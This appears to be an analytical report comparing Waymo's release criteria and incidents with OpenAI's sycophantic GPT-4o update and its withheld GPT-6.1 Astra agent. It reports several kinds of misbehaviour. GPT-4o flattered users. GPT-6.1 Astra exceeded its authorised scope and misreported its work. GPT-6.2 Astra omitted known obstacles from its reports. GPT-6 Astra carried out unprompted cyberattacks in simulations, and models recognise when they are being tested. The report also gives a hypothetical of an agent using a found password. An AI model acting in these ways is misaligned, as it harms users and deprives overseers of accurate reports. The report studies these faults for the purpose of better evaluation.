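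Waymo has also tested its software on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These tests give some evidence about deaths long before the cars have driven 275 million miles, but only for the kinds of crashes that human drivers already have.

A car that stopped whenever it was unsure would have few serious collisions but would be useless as a taxi. Waymo therefore measures impeded progress, meaning improper stops, slow driving and strandings (when staff have to retrieve the car). It sets target rates for delays to other vehicles and for stops near fast roads, and estimates how many collisions the stops might cause.

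This criterion conflicts with some of the others. A developer can reduce the number of blocked roads by making the car move more readily, but this also makes it more likely to move when it shouldn't. Waymo has a separate criterion for obeying traffic law. Staff must turn the law into testable requirements and compare the software's success rate per encounter with a target.

### Who approves a release

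Waymo approves releases at three levels. The expert responsible for each method proposes its target and reports how the candidate version performed. A steering committee of senior managers reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. The Safety Board then decides whether to release the version. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation begins, which makes it harder to lower a target after a disappointing result.

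Besides accepting or rejecting a version, the board can limit the conditions in which it may drive, start with part of the fleet, cap total mileage and divide the mileage between cities. A mileage cap limits the harm if a prediction is wrong. If Waymo predicted 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million miles but the true rate were ten times higher, a fleet restricted to 5 million miles would be expected to have 0.5 such crashes before the next decision.

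Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* says the company repeats the review for safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles. Each review can reuse data from earlier versions whose behaviour is still relevant. This means Waymo doesn't have to start again with every update, but it relies on correctly judging which behaviour the update has changed.

Failing any one of the twelve criteria does not formally block a release. Favarò and colleagues explain that the board weighs all of the evidence together and gives no criterion priority, though a single event has blocked a release in the past. Experienced people can use this freedom to catch a problem that no threshold covers, or to excuse a failed target when there is pressure to expand, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which they had done.

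A separate team of safety experts maintains Waymo's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the whole process works. The team did not develop the methods it examines, but it works for the same company. Developers of frontier AI models have also adopted safety cases.

### The missing numbers

Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets, and their criterion for high-severity scenarios has "X%" in place of a threshold. They argue that industry and regulators will have to agree on minimum benchmarks, but must first settle which measurements to use for combining different risks. They refer to other Waymo papers that explain how the company sets some of its targets.

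Part of this is persuasive. A required score of 90% on Waymo's own scenarios would mean little to a company that tests on easier scenarios, and competitors might treat a published minimum as good enough. But Waymo could disclose the targets it already uses, how it calculated them, and whether each release met them without anyone else's agreement.

The year before, Loba and colleagues had noted that Waymo did not disclose its specific requirements for removing safety drivers or publish its release documents. The 2025 criteria address only part of this problem. They show what Waymo measures, but two companies could adopt all twelve and accept very different amounts of risk.

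### The crash record

The newest comparison with human drivers is Waymo's own and covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The table gives crash counts derived from Waymo's published figures. The intervals are calculated as if the human crash rate were known exactly, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
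|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |

These reductions are far too large to be due to chance, and they have lasted as the service has grown. At 7.1 million miles, the reduction in injury crashes was already 80%, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

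The counts include crashes that other people caused. Waymo's cars did best at junctions, where they had 15 injury crashes between vehicles and human drivers would have had 404. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169.

Waymo chose the measurements and did the analysis, but it used methods from peer-reviewed papers and released the data for others to check. It adjusts the human crash rate to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Scanlon and colleagues cite a study in which Waymo's commercial service in San Francisco drove in areas where the human crash rate was more than 30% above the county's average. Without a 30% adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes there would still be about 87%, instead of 90%.

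IIHS did its own analysis of crash reports from 2021 to 2024, though it relied on Waymo for the mileage. It counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. The 95% interval for that reduction is about 59% to 75%, accounting only for uncertainty from the small number of crashes. Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to its own result.

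Results varied much more between cities. IIHS found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where it had data from few miles of driving. A company deciding whether to expand should not expect the overall average to apply in the next city.

The human drivers in the comparison include people in old cars, which might exaggerate Waymo's safety advantage. A comparison of insurance claims by the reinsurance company Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, suggests that this effect is small. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent car models.

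Waymo still doesn't report fatalities separately because it has too few miles for a statistical test. Its total is now almost exactly the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but that calculation requires a record with no fatalities, and Waymo's miles come from many software versions. The comparison also covers only ordinary streets, in cities with little snow. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo drives only where it has already mapped the roads.

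There is a strong case for releasing an imperfect system with this record, because waiting means more crashes by human drivers. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than people could prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. But Waymo also says its crash comparison is not meant to decide whether the cars are safe enough. A fleet can have far fewer injuries than human drivers and still do something dangerous that its operator could easily prevent.

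### Stopped school buses

In every US state, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October. The school district in Austin documented 19 violations. In one, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to KIOS's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

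Waymo filed a recall in December 2025 that covered 3,067 vehicles, according to Wilkins in *Waymo’s Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*. Waymo had already updated the vehicles' software by 17 November, so the recall did not take them off the road. Waymo reported no injuries.

The cause was a feature meant to keep cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A car would stop correctly, then calculate that it might be blocking the school bus, and drive on. The software resolved the conflict between impeded progress and traffic law the wrong way.

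The recall covered software released from 20 August onwards, so an update that Waymo's reviewers had approved probably introduced the fault. A test with a stationary bus would have missed it if the test ended once the car stopped. The crash predictions were also unlikely to reveal it, since the cars could still detect pedestrians and did not hit anyone. The criterion for traffic law should have caught the fault, but only if its scenarios included long stops at school buses and its target for them was strict, and Waymo has not published the scenarios or the target.

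Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said the November update had made the cars better than human drivers in this situation (KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025)). Waymo declined a request from Austin's school district to stop operating during drop-off and pick-up hours, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo says the board can restrict where and how much the cars drive while a risk is uncertain, and the district's request would have required only a small restriction.

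On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car passed a stopped bus in Austin, this time because of a human mistake. The car had stopped, and its software prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the bus, so "better than human drivers" may be a low standard for this manoeuvre.

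The first part of that incident would have passed as a success in a readiness test of the software alone. But customers and schoolchildren depend on both the software and the remote worker, so Waymo also needs to measure how often the workers answer correctly.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

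Neither statement settles how well the fix worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA's total is not public. The period after the fix may be longer than the period before it. If there were 10 incidents in the 13 weeks before the fix and 15 in the next 40 weeks, most would have come afterwards, even though the weekly rate had halved. The absence of citations is also weak evidence, because schools were closed for part of that time and police don't see every violation. The most useful figure would be violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, before and after the update.

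Land Line also describes a crash outside a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. A child ran out from between two queuing cars, and a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but hit her. She reported minor injuries. A collision-avoidance test can compare the car's braking with that of an attentive driver. It may not cover whether the car should have been more cautious near a school at drop-off time, which NHTSA is investigating.

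### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025, a fire caused a large power cut in San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked streets. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that one emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes and that staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Waymo shut down the service.

Waymo said after the power cut that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm, and that the outage had caused a backlog of these requests. Each request was a reasonable precaution, but the backlog left cars standing in the road.

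An average rate can hide this kind of failure. The 63 retrievals came all at once, on streets that emergency crews needed, but spread over a year at 2 million miles a week, they would average only one every 1.6 million miles. The usual calculations treat one car's trouble as independent of another's. If 1,000 cars each need help 1% of the time, about ten will need it at any moment, and a team that can handle 30 requests has plenty of spare capacity. But a power cut can leave hundreds of cars needing help at once.

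Waymo's criterion for impeded progress accounts for the scale of the service, but the number of remote workers seems to belong to a review of operational readiness alongside the twelve criteria. Favarò and colleagues describe that review only briefly. A useful release test would cut power to a whole simulated district and measure how long the last car blocks a junction, since the average delay would be a poor measure of whether a fire engine could get through.

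Waymo has since had to improve how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand, as officers often do when traffic lights fail. It filed a recall over this on 19 November 2026, after finishing the software update on 6 November. The recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly obstructed, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

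On the same day, Waymo filed a second recall because its cars could enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving. The two recalls covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Head Topics counts at least 13 earlier occasions, within five weeks in spring 2026, when Waymo cars drove into closed construction zones.

California barred Waymo from its freeways in November, and the company then stopped using freeways nationwide while it worked on a fix. The problem involved closed lanes and had caused no collisions or injuries. Waymo's comparison with human drivers could not have given much warning of it, because the comparison leaves out freeways.

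## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: released on good test results and withdrawn

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. Four days later, it began withdrawing the update completely because the model had become sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses this term for AI models that pursue human approval above all else, often through flattery and excessive agreement. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*).

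OpenAI said the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, whereas Waymo had a criterion for traffic law that should have caught its school-bus fault. Most of the test results OpenAI did have were good.

### How OpenAI reviewed an update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the review process in unusual detail. Each update changed the model's post-training, the stage that follows learning from a large body of text and shapes how the model behaves. In this stage, the model first learned to imitate good answers. It then wrote its own answers, which OpenAI rated with several reward signals, and training made highly rated answers more likely. Engineers tested many small changes to this process separately, then combined them into one model and submitted it for review.

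Offline evaluations tested the candidate on prepared questions, without users. They covered mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. These tests are easy to repeat, but they can reveal only the kinds of fault that someone thought to test for.

Experienced staff spot-checked the model by talking to it, looking for problems that automated tests might miss. OpenAI informally called these spot checks "vibe checks".

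Safety evaluations could block a release, but the blocking tests dealt mostly with malicious users seeking help to cause direct harm. OpenAI also tested answers on sensitive subjects such as suicide and health. It tested for deception and hallucination (false statements presented as fact), but used these tests more to track progress than to block a launch. If a model might be at the frontier of AI capability, OpenAI also checked it for severe risks such as bioweapons and had people deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour (red teaming). A routine update would not necessarily undergo either of these two checks.

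The last step was an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares its results with those of the existing version. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers users preferred, and how they used ChatGPT.

A candidate model could therefore fail the review for helping a criminal, but none of the tests that could block a release measured whether the model agreed too readily with a well-meaning person who was wrong.

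### Good numbers and uneasy experts

For *The New York Times*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many candidates for the April update and chose a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. One of these, called HH, stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly.

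OpenAI gives a similar account. Its offline results generally looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The company had to decide whether to withhold the update based on the testers' impressions alone. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told the *Times* that the team had set up a channel on the messaging service Slack to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal review. If so, OpenAI had a more specific warning than its explanation suggests, and the review had no way to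 take it into account.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, Willison (2025) says the company's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the spot checks. He is right about this case, but letting experts veto any release they feel uneasy about would be hard to put into practice. Staff who test every version will often dislike something about it, and some of their objections will be matters of taste.

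OpenAI could instead have used the objection to design a quick test. Suppose the new model flattered users excessively in 10% of its answers. A random sample of 30 answers would have a 96% chance of including at least one example, and a sample of 300 would include about 30 examples. Staff could have compared the sampled answers with the old model's answers to the same questions, without knowing which model had written which. The test would probably have taken a few days at most.

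### Five days in April

OpenAI gives the following timeline.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins the release |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as intended and changes its system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | A full rollback begins and takes about 24 hours |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation. Changing it is quick but has less effect than retraining the model, so OpenAI used the new prompt to reduce the problem while it prepared the rollback.

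The rollback did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which it described as more balanced. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the last couple of updates made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A company that plans to rely on rollback needs an earlier version good enough to return to.

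### Changes that looked harmless on their own

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent information. Each had looked beneficial to OpenAI on its own, but its early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

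Suppose, for example, that the main reward signal scores a candid answer 4 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the score 1.5 points towards the flattering answer. Any one change leaves the candid answer 2.5 points ahead, but all three together put the flattering answer half a point ahead, so training pushes the model towards flattery.

OpenAI tested the combined model, so it had a chance to notice this, but none of its tests measured flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler explanation from inside the company, that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked. The two explanations could both be true. OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes one change at a time, so how much each change contributed remains uncertain.

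### Why the A/B test favoured the fault

The A/B test measured whether users liked the model, and the model's fault was that it flattered them too much. Flattery is pleasant to read and can earn an immediate thumbs-up. A café owner whose business is failing may need a year to discover that the model's advice was bad, too late to affect the rating. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

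The A/B test was also a poor check on the training because both relied on users' reactions. User ratings had helped train the model to please people, and the test showed that it did. OpenAI needed a measurement that could reveal problems even when users liked the answers, such as experts' grades for the honesty of a random sample of answers.

Choosing the winner from several candidates may have made the problem worse. If five versions are equally helpful but flatter users to different degrees, the version that users like best may be the one that flatters most.

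Daily return visits are no better as a measure of benefit. People come back to a product because it is useful, but also because they have become dependent on it. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not prove that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may talk to a chatbot more. Either way, a rise in use isn't good evidence that users are better off.

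### From ten people to half a million

A fault that seriously affects one user in 1,000 would affect about ten people in a test with 10,000 users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI, so the same fault would affect 500,000 of them.

Ten cases are enough to discover a fault if somebody reads the right conversations, but too few to change an average noticeably. Even if all ten people gave a thumbs-down and everyone else behaved as before, the share of dissatisfied users would rise by only 0.1 percentage points. If that share is normally 5%, chance typically produces a difference of about 0.3 points between two groups of 10,000. The ten people might instead give a thumbs-up, since the fault is that the model tells them what they want to hear.

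The one in 1,000 is invented, but some real figures are close to it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations after August 2025 and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. A test of 10,000 users would include about seven such people. The figure shows how many vulnerable people a change in the model's personality can reach, but not how many people ChatGPT harmed, because many may have been ill already.

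The flattery was probably common, which is why users noticed it within days. Its most serious consequences would have been much rarer, and a small A/B test that compares averages is badly suited to finding them.

### Release as a way to learn

OpenAI argues that no company can predict every problem, and that real use helps it find subtle faults such as changes in tone. The April update gives this argument some support, because users exposed a fault in about two days that OpenAI's review had missed. The company also says that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Test questions written before that change would have included too few of these conversations.

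But learning from release works only if users notice the fault, the company hears about it and the damage can be repaired. A rollback replaces the model but can't restore a job that somebody left on its advice. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The cases were spread over several months, and the reporters did not attribute them to the April update. A crisis during a conversation doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it. Still, improving the next version can't undo harm of this kind.

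The people at greatest risk may also be the least likely to complain. In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from delighted users who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. OpenAI then searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of psychological distress. It therefore took months to understand the more dangerous effects, although it had learned within days that the flattery was annoying.

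Even where real use is the best way to learn about an update, a company can learn from far fewer people. Suppose an update causes irreversible harm to one user in a million before the company withdraws it. Releasing it to all 500 million users would harm 500 people, while releasing it to 1% of them would harm five. That 1% would still be 5 million people, more than enough for the company to receive complaints about flattery. OpenAI completed its rollout by the day after it began, which left little time to learn from one group of users before adding the next.

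Slower release makes people wait longer for improvements. If driverless taxis are delayed, human drivers could cause crashes in the meantime that the taxis would have avoided. But users would have lost little by waiting another fortnight for GPT-4o's new personality, because they already had a working version of the model.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was an expert's impression or an imperfect measurement and the A/B test looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and publish the known limitations of even small updates.

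GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was the first big test of these promises. OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on testing, for each major model. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes the sycophancy measurements that were missing in April.

| Model | Sycophancy score in offline tests (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast model | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 |

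OpenAI scored the models' answers to a fixed set of messages resembling real conversations. It also measured sycophancy in answers to real users in early A/B tests, where the fast model's rate was 69% lower than GPT-4o's for free users and 75% lower for paying users. These tests were a clear improvement on April's A/B test because they measured sycophancy directly instead of inferring quality from users' approval.

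OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in GPT-5's training. *GPT-5s Are Alive* warns that training against the sycophancy people can detect may eventually teach models a subtler kind, though it accepts that reducing blatant flattery is a large improvement for now. The fall in sycophancy in real conversations makes it unlikely that GPT-5 had only learned the test questions. That fall is weaker evidence against subtle flattery, which the scoring method might miss in both the tests and real conversations.

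The system card's section on sycophancy gives no score that would stop a release. The card also reports that GPT-5's fast model did significantly worse than GPT-4o at avoiding threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content in a new set of difficult conversations, but OpenAI still released it. OpenAI said that the sexual content was of low severity and that an earlier model had similar results on threatening hate speech, and it promised improvements. These may be good reasons, but outsiders can't tell how bad a result would have to be to block a launch.

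In August, OpenAI still considered emotional dependency difficult to measure, partly because it appeared rare. By late October, the company had a set of tests for emotional reliance, described in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). More than 170 mental health experts had helped with an update released on 3 October, which reduced responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65% to 80%, according to the addendum.

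A newer method estimates how often a model will misbehave without exposing any users to it. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card, OpenAI took real conversations with an older model, removed identifying details and had the new model rewrite the last answer in each. Software then labelled relevant behaviour in the new answers. This could have exposed the April flattery if OpenAI had included sycophancy among the labels. OpenAI acknowledges that conversations change over time and are hard to reconstruct faithfully. Because the older model wrote all the earlier answers, the method also can't show where a conversation would have gone if the new model had taken part from the start.

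Most published results still come from prepared tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* (2026) states that the results in the company's system cards are from offline evaluations unless otherwise noted.

The commercial pressure that favoured HH also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can pursue that goal responsibly, but it gives managers a reason to discount an expert's unease when the usage figures are good.

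### One prompt or a whole conversation

A single question, such as the one about the soggy cereal café, could expose the flattery in the April update. Other faults develop only as a conversation goes on. For example, a chatbot might respond sensibly when someone first mentions a strange theory but endorse it after an hour of encouragement. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) observes that most safety evaluations still examine responses to individual prompts.

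Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's safety is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. Anthropic recommends testing whole conversations because people often obtain harmful information by escalating gradually. The company writes that a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

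Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but together they reveal a plan for a romance scam. In Anthropic's tests, a second AI model plays the user and reacts to each answer, so each conversation can develop differently. The tested model fails if any of its answers is inappropriate.

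This rule makes long tests harder to pass even if the model does not deteriorate. If each answer independently has a 2% chance of being inappropriate, the model fails 2% of one-answer tests and 13% of seven-answer tests (1 − 0.98^7). The higher figure is a fair estimate of the risk in a longer conversation, but it doesn't show that the model's safeguards weaken as the conversation goes on.

*CompanionSafe* (2026), a study of AI companions, compares the risk in conversations of different lengths by running 1,300 simulated dialogues at each of one, three, five and seven turns. Researchers also need the failure rate at each turn to find out whether answers get worse as a conversation continues. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* measures this rate, including after the first unsafe answer. Both studies deliberately put the model under pressure, so their failure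 rates can't be assumed to apply to ordinary use.

Anthropic also warns against treating refusals as a measure of safety. A model that refused every question about suicide would score very well on refusals but leave a person in crisis without help. The April update had the opposite fault. It agreed too readily, and a test for harmful requests would have missed that too. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring unnecessary refusals alongside harmful answers.

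The AI models that grade simulated conversations can pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning, and Anthropic advises developers to check these graders against human experts. A grader trained on human ratings might also prefer flattering answers, as people do. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings tested.

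Problems can remain even after better testing, as they did with GPT-5, which OpenAI evaluated on conversations with many turns before release. In October 2025, the non-profit Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists found it better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said it could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards in long conversations meaningfully more reliable.

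## GPT-6.1 Astra: a more capable model that OpenAI did not release

In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update because users in its A/B test liked it, even though some of its testers felt uneasy about it. In September 2026, the company decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that was better than its predecessor at difficult work but worse at respecting the user's limits.

GPT-6.1 Astra was designed to handle complex tasks with little human help. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. On 28 September, the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had cancelled the release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within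 scope and authorization". The model also fell short in how it described its work to users.

In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued without asking the user's permission, or tried to use outside tools and services when this could be unsafe, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Deception here includes failing to report accurately what it had or hadn't done, which is a serious fault in an agent whether or not it had anything like an intention to mislead.

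### Persistence and scope

Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", OpenAI's word for giving up when a task becomes difficult. Suppose a manager asks an agent to update a sales report, but the agent doesn't have access to a file it needs. It could give up, ask for access, or use a colleague's password that it finds in another folder. Using the password would let the agent finish the report, but the manager didn't authorise it to do that.

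If training rewards finished reports, using the password earns the same reward as asking for access, and it is quicker. Developers can penalise such shortcuts, but too broad a penalty may teach the model to stop at every obstacle. Persistence and staying within scope don't always conflict, since a model that asks for access is doing both. But people want an agent like this so that they can leave it to work, and one that asks about every locked file will get little done overnight.

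GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to laziness than earlier models, and a simple sum of gains and losses could have favored it. Suppose that over 1,000 tasks, a new model finishes 40 more than the old one, saving an hour each time, but exceeds its authority in 5 more, each taking four hours to fix. The new model saves 20 hours overall.

This calculation no longer works if one of those five mistakes is sending a client's file to an outside service, because no amount of work will get the file back.

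Overstepping is worse when an agent doesn't reliably report it. If an agent exceeds its authority in 1% of tasks and admits it 90% of the time, users will be unaware of one case in every 1,000 tasks. If it exceeds its authority in 2% of tasks and admits it only 70% of the time, they will be unaware of six. These rates are invented, but GPT-6.1 Astra got worse on both measures, and the effects multiply. Users who rely on an agent's own account of its work also can't tell how much harm its mistakes are doing.

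Jain didn't explain this reasoning, saying only that OpenAI has an "extremely high bar" for the safety and alignment of models it ships to users. Alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. OpenAI treated scope and honest reporting as blocking criteria, at least on this occasion.

### What outsiders can check

OpenAI said which kinds of behaviour had got worse in GPT-6.1 Astra, but did not publish any scores or pass marks for the model. Scientists quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision not to release it, but Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said the company had not publicly explained what it meant by "scope" and "authorisation". Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

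Baronchelli also compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which nobody would expect a carmaker to sell. The comparison is partly fair, but nobody outside OpenAI can measure how often GPT-6.1 Astra fails and check the result against a standard, as engineers can with brakes.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the best clue to how OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, OpenAI tested whether it respected warnings, whether it deceived users about code or a broken search tool, and how it behaved in realistic work environments. OpenAI presumably ran similar tests on GPT-6.1 Astra, but it has not said which ones the model failed.

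GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, also had trouble staying within limits. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that in simulations the model spontaneously carried out cyberattacks significantly more often than two earlier OpenAI models, according to Vanguard. The simulations don't measure how often it would do this in ordinary use. Still, GPT-6 Astra had met OpenAI's standard for release less than four weeks before GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet it.

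OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after it confirmed the cancellation (nearly two months, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Its system card, which thezvi quotes in the blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work.

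That is close to one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. OpenAI may have found it milder or rarer in the new model, but outsiders can't tell without the older model's scores. The release does show that OpenAI will ship a model that reports its work less honestly than the last one did, which rules out the simplest interpretation of the September decision.

Good test results also need careful interpretation, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The system card reports more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models with a strong tendency to reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect a model to behave better when it recognises a test. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do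 better in real use, so the tests may be a reasonable way to compare GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor, even if they poorly estimate how often either would misbehave.

### Dependable models can still be dangerous

OpenAI's stated reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra concern whether users can depend on it. The company judges the risk of severe harm separately, under its Preparedness Framework. A model can be dependable and still have capabilities that could cause severe harm. One that follows every instruction and reports honestly would help a criminal break into a hospital's computers as well as it would help the hospital's accounts department.

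OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a policy of tracking capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI chose these areas because their risks are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Each area has two thresholds.

| Level | Meaning | When OpenAI requires safeguards |
|---|---|---|
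| High | The model could amplify existing routes to severe harm | Before deployment |
| Critical | The model could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm | During development as well |

The requirement to protect a Critical model during development applies whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy it, according to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

OpenAI can still sell a model that crosses a threshold if it adds safeguards and judges that they reduce the risk enough. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on the safeguards. It assesses the remaining risk and can recommend release, more tests or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

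The two release questions call for different measurements. For dangerous capabilities, the measure should be something like pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, because an attacker can try again after a failure. If a model breaks into a system in 10% of independent attempts, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of getting in at least once, so a 10% success rate is alarming. For dependability, the measure should be something like pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. An agent that stays within scope in 99% of independent tasks has only a 37% chance of doing so in all 100 tasks, so a 99% success rate may be too low.

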